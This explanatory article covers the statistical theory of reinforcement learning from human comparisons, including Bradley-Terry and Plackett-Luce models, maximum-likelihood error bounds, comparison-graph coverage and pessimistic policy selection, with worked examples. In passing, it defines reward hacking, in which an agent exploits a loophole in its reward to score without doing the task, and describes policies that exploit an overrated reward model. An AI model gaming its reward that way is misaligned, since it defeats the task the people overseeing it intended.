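# Provable reinforcement learning from pairwise and K-wise human comparisons

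## What is learned from comparisons, and what a guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make better choices by trial and error. In the standard version, a designer supplies a reward, a number that measures how good each choice was, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In learning from human comparisons, a labeller instead states a preference between two or more things the agent has done, and an algorithm infers from many such answers how the agent should behave.

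The approach is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011 and treats RLHF as the broader term, because it also includes numerical feedback, corrections and natural-language comments. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. The theory concerns how many comparisons are enough for near-optimal behaviour, and under what conditions on the data and the labellers that number holds.

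### Two examples: a language model and a robot

A language model receives a prompt, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for one's career, and writes a response. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the language model is the policy. The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures the quality of response a to prompt s. Nobody observes the reward, but the theory assumes that it exists and that the labellers' answers depend on it. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward.

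If each prompt arrives independently of earlier responses, and each round ends after one response, the problem is a contextual bandit. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this format to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In each round, the model receives a random customer prompt and gives one response, which earns one reward. A response consists of many tokens (words or fragments of words), but the learned reward applies to the whole response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this single-step structure as the usual one for language models, but notes that a conversation of several turns may call for a longer format.

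Controlling a robot takes a sequence of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. At each time step, Hopper is in some state (the positions and speeds of its parts), the policy chooses an action (the forces at its joints), and the simulated physics produce the next state. Such a problem can be described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the number of steps H, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A trajectory is one run through the process, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. A weak push at take-off may not reduce the reward at that step but can still ruin the landing. A contextual bandit is an MDP with H = 1, so it has no such delayed effects.

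### Why people compare and do not score

It is hard to write a reward formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. If the formula only approximates the goal, the agent may exploit a loophole and collect reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Demonstrations don't require a formula, but they need a capable demonstrator, and few people could show a one-legged machine how to somersault. For text, people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book.

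The remaining option is to ask people for scores, say from 1 to 10. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons work better for the algorithm, by fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The scores in that test came from the simulator, not from people, so the case for comparisons rests mainly on how much easier it is for people to give them reliably.

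A comparison of two options gives at most one bit of information, and only about the difference between them. In the Hopper robot task, labellers watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and each answer covered every action in both clips. The algorithm then has to work out which actions led to the preference, a problem known as credit assignment.

### From comparisons to a policy

The usual pipeline collects comparisons, fits a reward model to them and then optimises a policy against that model. Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, and first tuned it on responses that labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The team used these pairs to train a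 reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for preferred responses. Finally, they tuned the language model on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels, to raise the reward model's output. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, and included a KL penalty in the objective to discourage the model from moving away from where it was at the start of this step.

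For Hopper, the same parts ran at the same time. While the policy trained against the current reward model, people compared clips of its recent attempts, and their answers continually updated the reward model. Learning the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

In both cases, labellers' inconsistent answers introduce errors into the reward model, and training then steers the policy toward responses that the reward model rates highly, including ones it overrates. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. RLHF in any form is now one component of language model training, which Lambert says also includes tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

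### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

To infer a reward from preferences, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of the theory starts from the Bradley-Terry model. For options a and b with hidden rewards r(a) and r(b), it sets

P(labeller prefers a to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, so the labeller picks the worse option about once in four times. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. For trajectories, r is the total reward of the clip.

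Since only the difference in rewards enters the formula, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change labellers' choices, and no amount of data can reveal the absolute level. Researchers fix the level by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. The data can reveal the scale, however, because doubling all rewards makes labellers more decisive.

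InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers answered independently, each would have picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

The sigmoid is one choice of link function, the function that turns a reward difference into a probability. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proved its result for a linear link, in which the probability is one half plus a constant times the difference. Christiano and colleagues used the sigmoid but assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even on easy questions. Under this assumption, the probability never exceeds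 0.95, however large the reward difference. A deeper objection, which applies to every link function of this kind, is that some preferences fit no single reward.

For rankings, the standard extension is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of draws: the labeller picks the top option from all K with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the next from those that remain, and so on. Numbering the options from first place to last,

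P(1, 2, ..., K) = product over k = 1, ..., K of exp(r(k)) / (exp(r(k)) + ... + exp(r(K))).

If responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 1 and 0, response 1 comes first with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. Of the two that remain, response 2 comes next with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. Response 3 is then certain to come last, so the order 1-2-3 has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. This correct order is the most likely of the six, but it appears slightly less than half the time. The reverse order has probability 0.024. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

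### How to read a guarantee

The yardstick for a learned policy is its suboptimality: the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. On one of them the learned policy gives the best response, and on the other it gives a response whose reward is 0.4 too low. Its suboptimality is 0.2. A typical guarantee then reads as follows:

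With probability at least 1 − δ, suboptimality is at most C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) obtain a guarantee of this form for one of their methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Here n is the number of comparisons, and the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, whose weights the learner has to estimate. C stands for everything else, such as the range of the rewards and how well the compared options cover those that matter.

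With C = 1, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,300, the bound is 0.1. Halving it takes four times the data, 5,200 comparisons, because n is under a square root. Increasing confidence takes much less data than improving accuracy. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at the same n raises the bound only to 0.114. The number of features, d, matters more. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. At that size, a bound of 0.1 takes about 410,000 comparisons with C = 1.

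The probability 1 − δ is over the randomness in the data, both in which pairs came up and in how the labellers answered. It is not the share of prompts to which the policy responds well. Suboptimality is an average over prompts, so a policy can meet the bound and still do badly on a rare prompt. The comparison model sets the unit of suboptimality, so if the gap were 0.1 on every prompt, a Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer the best policy's response 52.5% of the time. The bound is an upper limit on suboptimality under stated assumptions. Actual performance may be much better, and if the assumptions fail, the guarantee no longer applies.

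### What the guarantees count

Guarantees differ in where the comparisons come from. In the offline setting, the data are fixed before learning starts. In the online setting, the learner gathers comparisons as it goes and can request comparisons of options that its current policy produces. Christiano and colleagues tested the difference by collecting all comparisons at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. InstructGPT lies between the two settings but closer to the offline one, since most of its comparisons came from models trained before the reinforcement learning step and only some from later policies.

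Online learning can also be judged by regret, which is the sum of the suboptimalities of all choices made while learning. When each round compares two policies, both count, as in Novoseller and colleagues' definition. A regret of 200 over 10,000 choices means an average suboptimality of 0.02. If regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, four times as many choices double the regret and halve the average. Low regret therefore implies that a policy drawn at random from those used is good on average. A learner with high regret may still finish with an excellent policy, since it may have tried many bad options early on. Regret is the right measure in a clinical trial, where each bad choice harms a patient. For a language model, suboptimality at the end is usually what matters, because a poor draft that only a paid labeller sees wastes little more than the labeller's time.

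There are also two measures of how much data an algorithm needs. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment needed to reach a stated error, and query complexity is the number of questions put to people. (Papers on fixed data often say "sample complexity" for the number of comparisons.) *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts the two separately because human answers often cost more than simulated steps. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, and a simulator that can start from any state, one of its algorithms reaches error ε with a number of steps of order H³SA/ε² and a number of comparisons of order H²SA/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The result requires the preferences to meet a consistency condition, and the chance of one policy beating another to grow at least in proportion to the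 difference in their values.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, those expressions come to 40 million steps and 4 million comparisons before constants. The same paper gives a lower bound of order SA/ε², or 40,000 comparisons, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. Hopper took only 900 comparisons. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers the worst case over problems where each state is a separate entry in a table. Hopper's reward model was a neural network that generalized from one position to similar ones, and tabular bounds do not account for the comparisons this saves.

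### A short history

The theory began with dueling bandits, a problem without states in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and sees which one wins. Yue and Joachims published early work on it in 2009, and a large literature on regret followed. Sequences of actions proved harder because the learner chooses policies, while chance helps determine the trajectories that people compare. Novoseller and colleagues gave what they describe as the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their algorithm draws two plausible models of the environment and the reward, runs the best policy for each, and asks the user which trajectory they prefer. The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and holds only asymptotically, as the amount of experience grows without limit. Xu and colleagues objected that the time needed for the guarantee to apply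 could be exponential in H, and supplied the first bounds for a finite number of steps and comparisons.

There are too many possible prompts to list in a table, so later work used function approximation, in which the learner estimates a function of features instead of one entry per state. Pacchiano and colleagues did this for linear rewards in 2021. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to general function classes in *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), where the learner keeps a set of policies that could still be near-optimal and compares the two from which it expects to learn most. More recently, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that comparisons of trajectories allow the same sample complexity guarantee as a numerical reward for each whole trajectory. Most of the earlier work assumed a learner that chooses its own comparisons and tries to keep regret low. In 2023,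 Zhu and colleagues instead studied the setting OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with fixed data, rankings of K responses and the quality of the final policy as the target. They proved that the standard way of fitting the reward model recovers the reward in the directions that the comparisons cover, but that a policy which only maximises the fitted reward can fail.

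## Estimating a reward from pairwise comparisons

The standard way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the labellers' answers most probable. For example, if labellers prefer response a to response b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.73, so the estimated reward difference is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

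In practice most responses appear in only a few comparisons, so the reward needs some structure that carries information from one pair to another. The theory usually assumes a linear reward, the weighted sum of features from the previous section:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + ... + θ_d φ_d(s, a).

Here φ(s, a) lists the d known features and θ lists the d unknown weights. In a language model, the features can come from the last hidden layer. Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed and estimate only θ, although training a real reward model can change the features too.

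### The likelihood depends only on differences

For comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Let yᵢ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, yᵢ = 1 with probability sigmoid(θ · xᵢ). The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) minimises the loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) × sum over i of [yᵢ log sigmoid(θ · xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log sigmoid(−θ · xᵢ)].

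As Liu and colleagues point out, this is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs, so the loss depends on the features only through those differences. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so comparisons leave a separate constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. For example, a feature that measures prompt length has the same value for both responses, so the difference is zero and the data contain no information about its weight.

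This ambiguity does not affect the choice of a policy, because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. However, the learned reward cannot be used to compare the quality of responses to different prompts.

The loss may also have no minimum at any finite θ. If one response wins every comparison, a larger reward for it always fits the data better. When the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, the better one wins ten out of ten comparisons about 4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues ensure that a minimum exists by limiting the length of θ to B and the length of each feature vector to L. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

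### The error bound

The bound uses the comparison covariance, a d × d matrix built from the feature differences:

Σ = (1/n) × sum over i of xᵢxᵢᵀ.

It defines a way to measure the length of a vector v:

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) = √((1/n) × sum over i of (v · xᵢ)²).

If v = θ̂ − θ* is the difference between the estimated and true weights, then v · xᵢ is the error in the predicted reward difference for pair i. The norm of v is therefore the root-mean-square of these errors over the pairs that labellers compared.

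Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds this quantity. When Σ is invertible, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a universal constant, and the curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. The lemma treats the compared pairs as fixed, so the probability 1 − δ is over the labellers' answers only. The lemma assumes that the answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward is linear in the known features.

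### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the curvature of the loss around θ* with the noise in its gradient. The flatter the loss is around θ*, the farther noisy answers can move its minimum.

The curvature comes from the slope of the sigmoid,

sigmoid′(z) = sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)) = 1 / (2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)).

For a single comparison, the second derivative of the loss with respect to z = θ · xᵢ equals this slope, whichever response wins. The slope is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. If reward differences lie between −R and R for all permitted weights, the slope is never below

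γ = 1 / (2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)).

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The average loss over the comparisons at θ̂ exceeds its linear approximation around θ* by at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

The noise appears in the gradient of the loss at θ*, which is

g = −(1/n) × sum over i of (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the true probability that the first response wins. Each term yᵢ − pᵢ averages zero and has a variance of at most 1/4. The proof measures g in the norm that uses the inverse of Σ, which puts all directions on the same scale. Each of the d directions then contributes at most 1/(4n) to the expected squared length, so the total is at most d/(4n). To turn this average into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ, the proof applies a concentration inequality, which adds a term of order log(1/δ)/n.

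Since the MLE minimises the loss, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. This gives

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ |g · Δ| ≤ ‖g‖_Σ⁻¹ × ‖Δ‖_Σ.

Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ shows that the error is at most 2/γ times the length of the gradient, which is the stated bound up to a constant.

The argument relies on the reward being linear in θ. For smooth nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound, but with an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

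### Directions that labellers never compare

The lemma does not bound the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ*, and in general no such bound is possible. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so every comparison is informative about the second weight and none about the first. The comparison covariance is

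Σ = [0, 0; 0, 1],

and ‖Δ‖_Σ is simply the absolute error in the second weight.

If the true weights are (1, 1), the estimate (−1, 1) fits the answers equally well. Its error in the Σ norm is zero, although its ordinary distance from the truth is 2. A third response with features (3, 0) has a true reward of 3, compared with 2 for the response (1, 1), but their estimated rewards are −3 and 0. More comparisons of the original pair would never correct this ranking, so a good estimate in the Σ norm can still lead to a poor policy.

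Coverage can also be partial. Suppose 1% of the pairs differ by 1 in the first feature only, and the rest differ by 1 in the second feature only. Σ then has 0.01 and 0.99 on its diagonal. If the lemma guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in the Σ norm, the first weight may be off by as much as 1, while the second is within about 0.1. Lowering the bound on the first weight's error to 0.1 takes 100 times as many comparisons in the same proportions.

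For a new pair with feature difference v, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) × ‖Δ‖_Σ. The first factor is smaller when the data contain more differences in the direction of v.

When Σ has no inverse, the full version of the lemma replaces it with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is any positive number, and adds λB² under the square root. With a suitable λ, this increases the bound by only a constant factor. For a direction that none of the comparisons cover, however, the bound on the error is of order B, no better than the bound on θ assumed at the start.

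### Separate items and the comparison graph

In the simplest case, there is one prompt and the options share no features, so each has its own reward. Each option's feature vector has a 1 in that option's position and 0 elsewhere, so d is the number of options and θ is the list of their rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analysed this case in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and Zhu and colleagues generalised their proof.

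The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that labellers compare. The covariance Σ is now the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve a given item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that are between a given pair of items.

The graph has to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. If the players in two chess leagues never meet, adding 5 to the strength of everyone in one league changes no predicted result, so their games can't show which league is stronger. Once the graph is connected, fixing the sum of the rewards at zero determines them all. If every response to every prompt had a separate reward, the graph would split into at least one part per prompt, leaving at least one undetermined constant per prompt.

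A connected comparison graph does not guarantee a finite estimate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford that the unrestricted MLE exists only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In the chess example, a single match between the leagues would connect the graph, but the estimated gap between them would still be infinite.

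The shape of a connected graph affects how accurate the individual rewards are. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward range, the total squared error over all items is at most of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This eigenvalue is zero for a disconnected graph and reaches its maximum, 2/(d − 1), when labellers compare all pairs equally often. The best possible total squared error is therefore of order d²/n.

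The table compares four patterns. In a star, every comparison includes one central item. In a chain, each item is compared only with its neighbours. In a barbell, the items form two equal groups, with every pair compared within each group but only one pair compared across them. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the estimated reward difference for the hardest pair, using the usual large-sample formula for the MLE. The calculation assumes 100 items with equal true rewards and 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs compared in each pattern.

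| Pattern | Order of total squared error | Standard error, hardest pair |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | d²/n | 0.06 |
| Star | d²/n | 0.09 |
| Barbell | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 0.33 |
| Chain | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 0.63 |

In the chain, the estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of 99 estimated differences, so their errors accumulate. In the barbell, every estimated difference between the groups depends on one pair, which receives about 41 of the 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, that pair would receive about four. If the two items are equally good, there is a one in eight chance that all four answers agree, and the MLE is then infinite.

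Shah and colleagues also used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test the effect of graph shape. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The results generally agreed with the theory, with the all-pairs pattern doing best and the chain worst. This was a more demanding test than a simulation because the workers' answers did not have to follow the assumed model.

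Accurate estimates don't require comparing every pair of items, which for 100 items would mean 4,950 pairs. Shah and colleagues show that an expander, a graph with few lines per item but no bottlenecks, gives an error of the same order as comparing every pair, and they recommend it when the number of comparisons is limited. Choosing pairs at random can also work. According to Fang and colleagues, if each pair of d items enters the graph independently with the same probability, the graph becomes connected once that probability reaches about log(d)/d, or 4.6% for 100 items. At a probability of this order, with a large enough constant, the largest error for any single item also tends to zero as the number of items grows. This is stronger than a small average error, which would still allow a large error for one item.

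### A matching lower bound

No estimator can improve on the MLE's dependence on d and n. For separate items, Shah and colleagues prove that any estimator's worst-case expected squared error in the Laplacian norm is at least of order d/n when n is large enough, which matches the square of the upper bound. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to their lemma.

The proof constructs a set of possible reward vectors whose size grows exponentially with d. Any two of them are a squared distance of order d/n apart, so an estimator with a much smaller error could identify the true one. But the vectors are close enough that n answers contain too little information to do this. Any estimator must therefore make errors of about this size on at least some of them.

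Shah and colleagues show that numerical scores give an error with the same dependence on d and n as one-bit comparisons, so the choice between them depends on the noise in each. In seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, they asked some workers for scores and others for comparisons, and converted the scores into comparisons. Direct comparisons had fewer errors or disagreements on six of the seven tasks. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% with direct comparisons and 17% with converted scores. Comparisons were also faster on all seven tasks.

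### The cost of a wide reward range

The upper and lower bounds depend differently on the reward range R. The upper bound contains 1/γ², which grows roughly as exp(2R). The table shows the effect of this factor on the example from the previous section, with d = 10, δ = 0.05 and C = 1. Without the factor γ, that example needed 1,300 comparisons for a bound of 0.1.

| R | Chance that the better option wins at difference R | γ | 1/γ² | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
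|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 26 | 34,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 29 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million | 630 billion |

Zhu and colleagues compute γ with R = LB in their lemma but with R = 2LB in its proof. The value in the proof is correct, because each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. If LB = 5, the lemma's formula gives γ = 0.0066 instead of 0.000045, which understates the required number of comparisons by a factor of about 21,000.

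Large reward differences are hard to measure because the answers become predictable. At a difference of 5, labellers choose the worse option about once in 150 comparisons, so telling a difference of 5 from one of 6 depends on a few such answers. Shah and colleagues show that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the worst-case error in estimating the rewards grows without limit if their range does.

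The factor 1/γ² can still greatly overstate the number of comparisons needed. For a single pair with a true difference of 1, 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.23. At a difference of 5, the same precision takes about 3,000 comparisons, 30 times as many, whereas 1/γ² rises by a factor of 875. The gap arises because predictable answers also have a small variance, which the proof replaces with a fixed upper limit. In addition, γ depends on the largest possible difference, even if most pairs are close. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can use this to remove the exponential factor from the leading term of its guarantee.

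## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

The simplest way to turn a fitted reward into a policy is to choose, for each prompt, the response with the highest estimated reward. With a fixed set of comparisons, this greedy policy can be poor even if the reward estimate converges in the Σ norm. A large error on a rarely compared pair hardly changes that norm, but a single large overestimate can lead the policy to choose a poor response.

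### How one misleading answer can decide the policy

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, each with its own reward parameter. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Labellers compare A with B n times and A with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins its comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, the MLE puts C above A by as much as the limit on the rewards allows, so the greedy policy picks C and loses 1. If A wins, the greedy policy picks A, provided n is large enough to rank A above B. The expected loss therefore stays near 0.27 however large n grows.

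Meanwhile, the error in the Σ norm shrinks to zero. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the limit lets C's reward exceed A's by at most 4. The estimated difference between A and C is then off by 5. But only one of the comparisons is between A and C, so on its own this pair produces an error of 5/√10,000 = 0.05.

More comparisons of A with C would solve the problem, since C wins a majority of 25 comparisons only about 0.7% of the time. Having more responses like C makes the problem worse. If ten such responses are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so the reward model probably overrates some of them.

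### A four-action example

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for linear rewards (Theorem 3.9). They show that there is a problem with one state and four actions in which the greedy policy has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), which give the following rewards.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
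| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Labellers make n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one of a2 with a3. They never see a4, the best action. Since a1 and a2 differ only in the second feature, their comparisons give an accurate estimate of the second weight. Only the comparison of a2 with a3 gives information about the first weight. If a2 wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the estimated first weight is positive, so a1 appears better than a4 and a2 appears better than a3. The greedy policy then picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1.

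The published proof also requires a2 to win more than 45% of its comparisons with a1, which happens with probability at least one half when n > 500. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.5 gives 0.13, which establishes the bound of 0.1. The true expected loss approaches 0.27 as n grows. The theorem also holds for smaller n, which the published proof does not cover. If a2 beats a3, the first weight can fail to be positive only if a1 wins nearly all of at least six comparisons with a2, because the limit on the length of θ then forces a trade-off between the weights. The chance of this is at most about 2%.

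### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Pessimism means scoring each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, taken over all prompts. The pessimistic MLE of Zhu and colleagues has three steps:

1. Build a confidence set around the MLE. It contains every permitted θ for which ‖θ − θ̂‖ in the norm of Σ + λI is at most f, where f is the error bound from the previous section. The true weights lie in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
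2. Give each policy its worst-case value, Ĵ(π) = the minimum of θ · (φ̄(π) − v) over all θ in the set. The reference vector v is a fixed baseline.
3. Choose the policy with the highest Ĵ(π).

Without the limit on the length of θ, the minimum has a simple formula:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − f × ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹.

This is the estimated value minus a penalty, which is large when the policy differs from the baseline in directions that the comparisons rarely cover. Leaving out the length limit can only lower the score, so the score remains a valid lower bound.

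In the example with A, B and C, let v be the features of A. Each response's score is then its lowest plausible difference from A, so A scores zero. With n = 1,000, B scores a little below −1. For C, an exact 95% limit for one pair is easier to use than f, which contains an unspecified constant. A response that is worse than A by 2.9 wins one comparison in 20, so after a single win the lowest plausible difference for C is −2.9. The pessimistic policy therefore picks A whether or not C wins.

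C would need five wins in a row before its lower limit rose above zero, because an equally good response wins five in a row only 3% of the time. If C were worse by 1, it would win five in a row about once in 700 attempts.

Pessimism protects against overrated responses, but it can miss a good response that the data barely cover. If C were better than A by 1, the pessimistic policy would still pick A after one comparison and lose 1. The greedy policy would lose only 0.27 on average, since C would probably win the comparison.

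### The coverage coefficient

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues describes when pessimism succeeds. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ c × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) × Λ,

where Λ = ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_(Σ+λI)⁻¹.

Here c is a universal constant, π* is the best policy and Λ is the coverage coefficient. A small Λ means the comparisons contain plenty of information about how the best policy differs from the baseline. For example, if a share p of the comparisons are between the best response and the baseline, and no other comparisons connect the two, then Λ = 1/√p (with λ = 0). A share of 25% gives Λ = 2 and a share of 1% gives Λ = 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows with Λ², so the smaller share requires 25 times as many.

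If C is the best response and labellers compare it only once, Λ is √(n + 1). This cancels the factor of 1/√n in the bound, so the guarantee does not improve as n grows, which matches the failure described above.

The proof writes the suboptimality as a sum of three differences. With J(π) as the true value relative to the baseline and π̂ as the pessimistic policy,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

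Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, no policy's worst-case value exceeds its true value, so Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is also at most zero. J(π*) − J(π̂) is therefore at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), the gap between the best policy's true and worst-case values. Both the true weights and the worst-case weights are within f of θ̂, so this gap is at most 2fΛ.

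A similar argument for the greedy policy leaves an extra term, the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates that policy's value. Bounding this term requires good coverage of every policy the greedy step might choose.

In the four-action example, a4 is well covered even though labellers never see it. Its features differ from those of a3 by (0, 1, 0), the same as the difference between a1 and a2. With the features of a3 as the baseline, Λ = √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. The pessimistic policy avoids a1 and a2 because the first weight is very uncertain. It may pick a3 at first, with a suboptimality of 0.1, and moves to a4 once the data show that the second weight is positive. Theorem 3.9 bounds the policy's suboptimality by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

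### Why the baseline matters

The baseline v is necessary because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. In the earlier example, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the coverage coefficient of the response (1, 1) is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 100 when λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it does not affect which response is better. Setting v = (1, 0) subtracts the first feature, which reduces the coefficient to at most 1.

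Subtracting v changes every policy's true value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But it does affect the penalties, so it can change which policy the algorithm picks. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data. When prompts vary, a natural choice is the average feature vector of a baseline policy whose responses labellers have often compared with others.

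### What coverage of one policy buys

Covering only the best policy can take far fewer comparisons than covering every policy. Suppose a prompt has a baseline response and 1,000 alternatives. If labellers compare every alternative with the baseline equally often, each alternative accounts for 0.1% of the comparisons, so Λ² = 1,000. If half of all comparisons are instead between the baseline and the best alternative, Λ² = 2, and the same bound requires 500 times fewer comparisons. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) describes coverage of an optimal policy as one of the weakest assumptions in the offline learning literature.

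People who collect comparisons don't know in advance which response is best, so they cannot aim for this coverage directly. In practice, the assumption holds only if the models that produced the compared responses already gave some very good ones, or at least some that reveal the relevant features. No one can check the assumption from the data, because Λ depends on the unknown best policy. But anyone with the features and the list of compared pairs can compute the coefficient of a given policy.

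The guarantee is useful even if the data don't cover the best policy, because the theorem still holds when any other policy replaces π* in both the suboptimality and Λ. The pessimistic policy therefore does almost as well as any policy that the data cover well. For example, it still matches A even if C is actually the best response.

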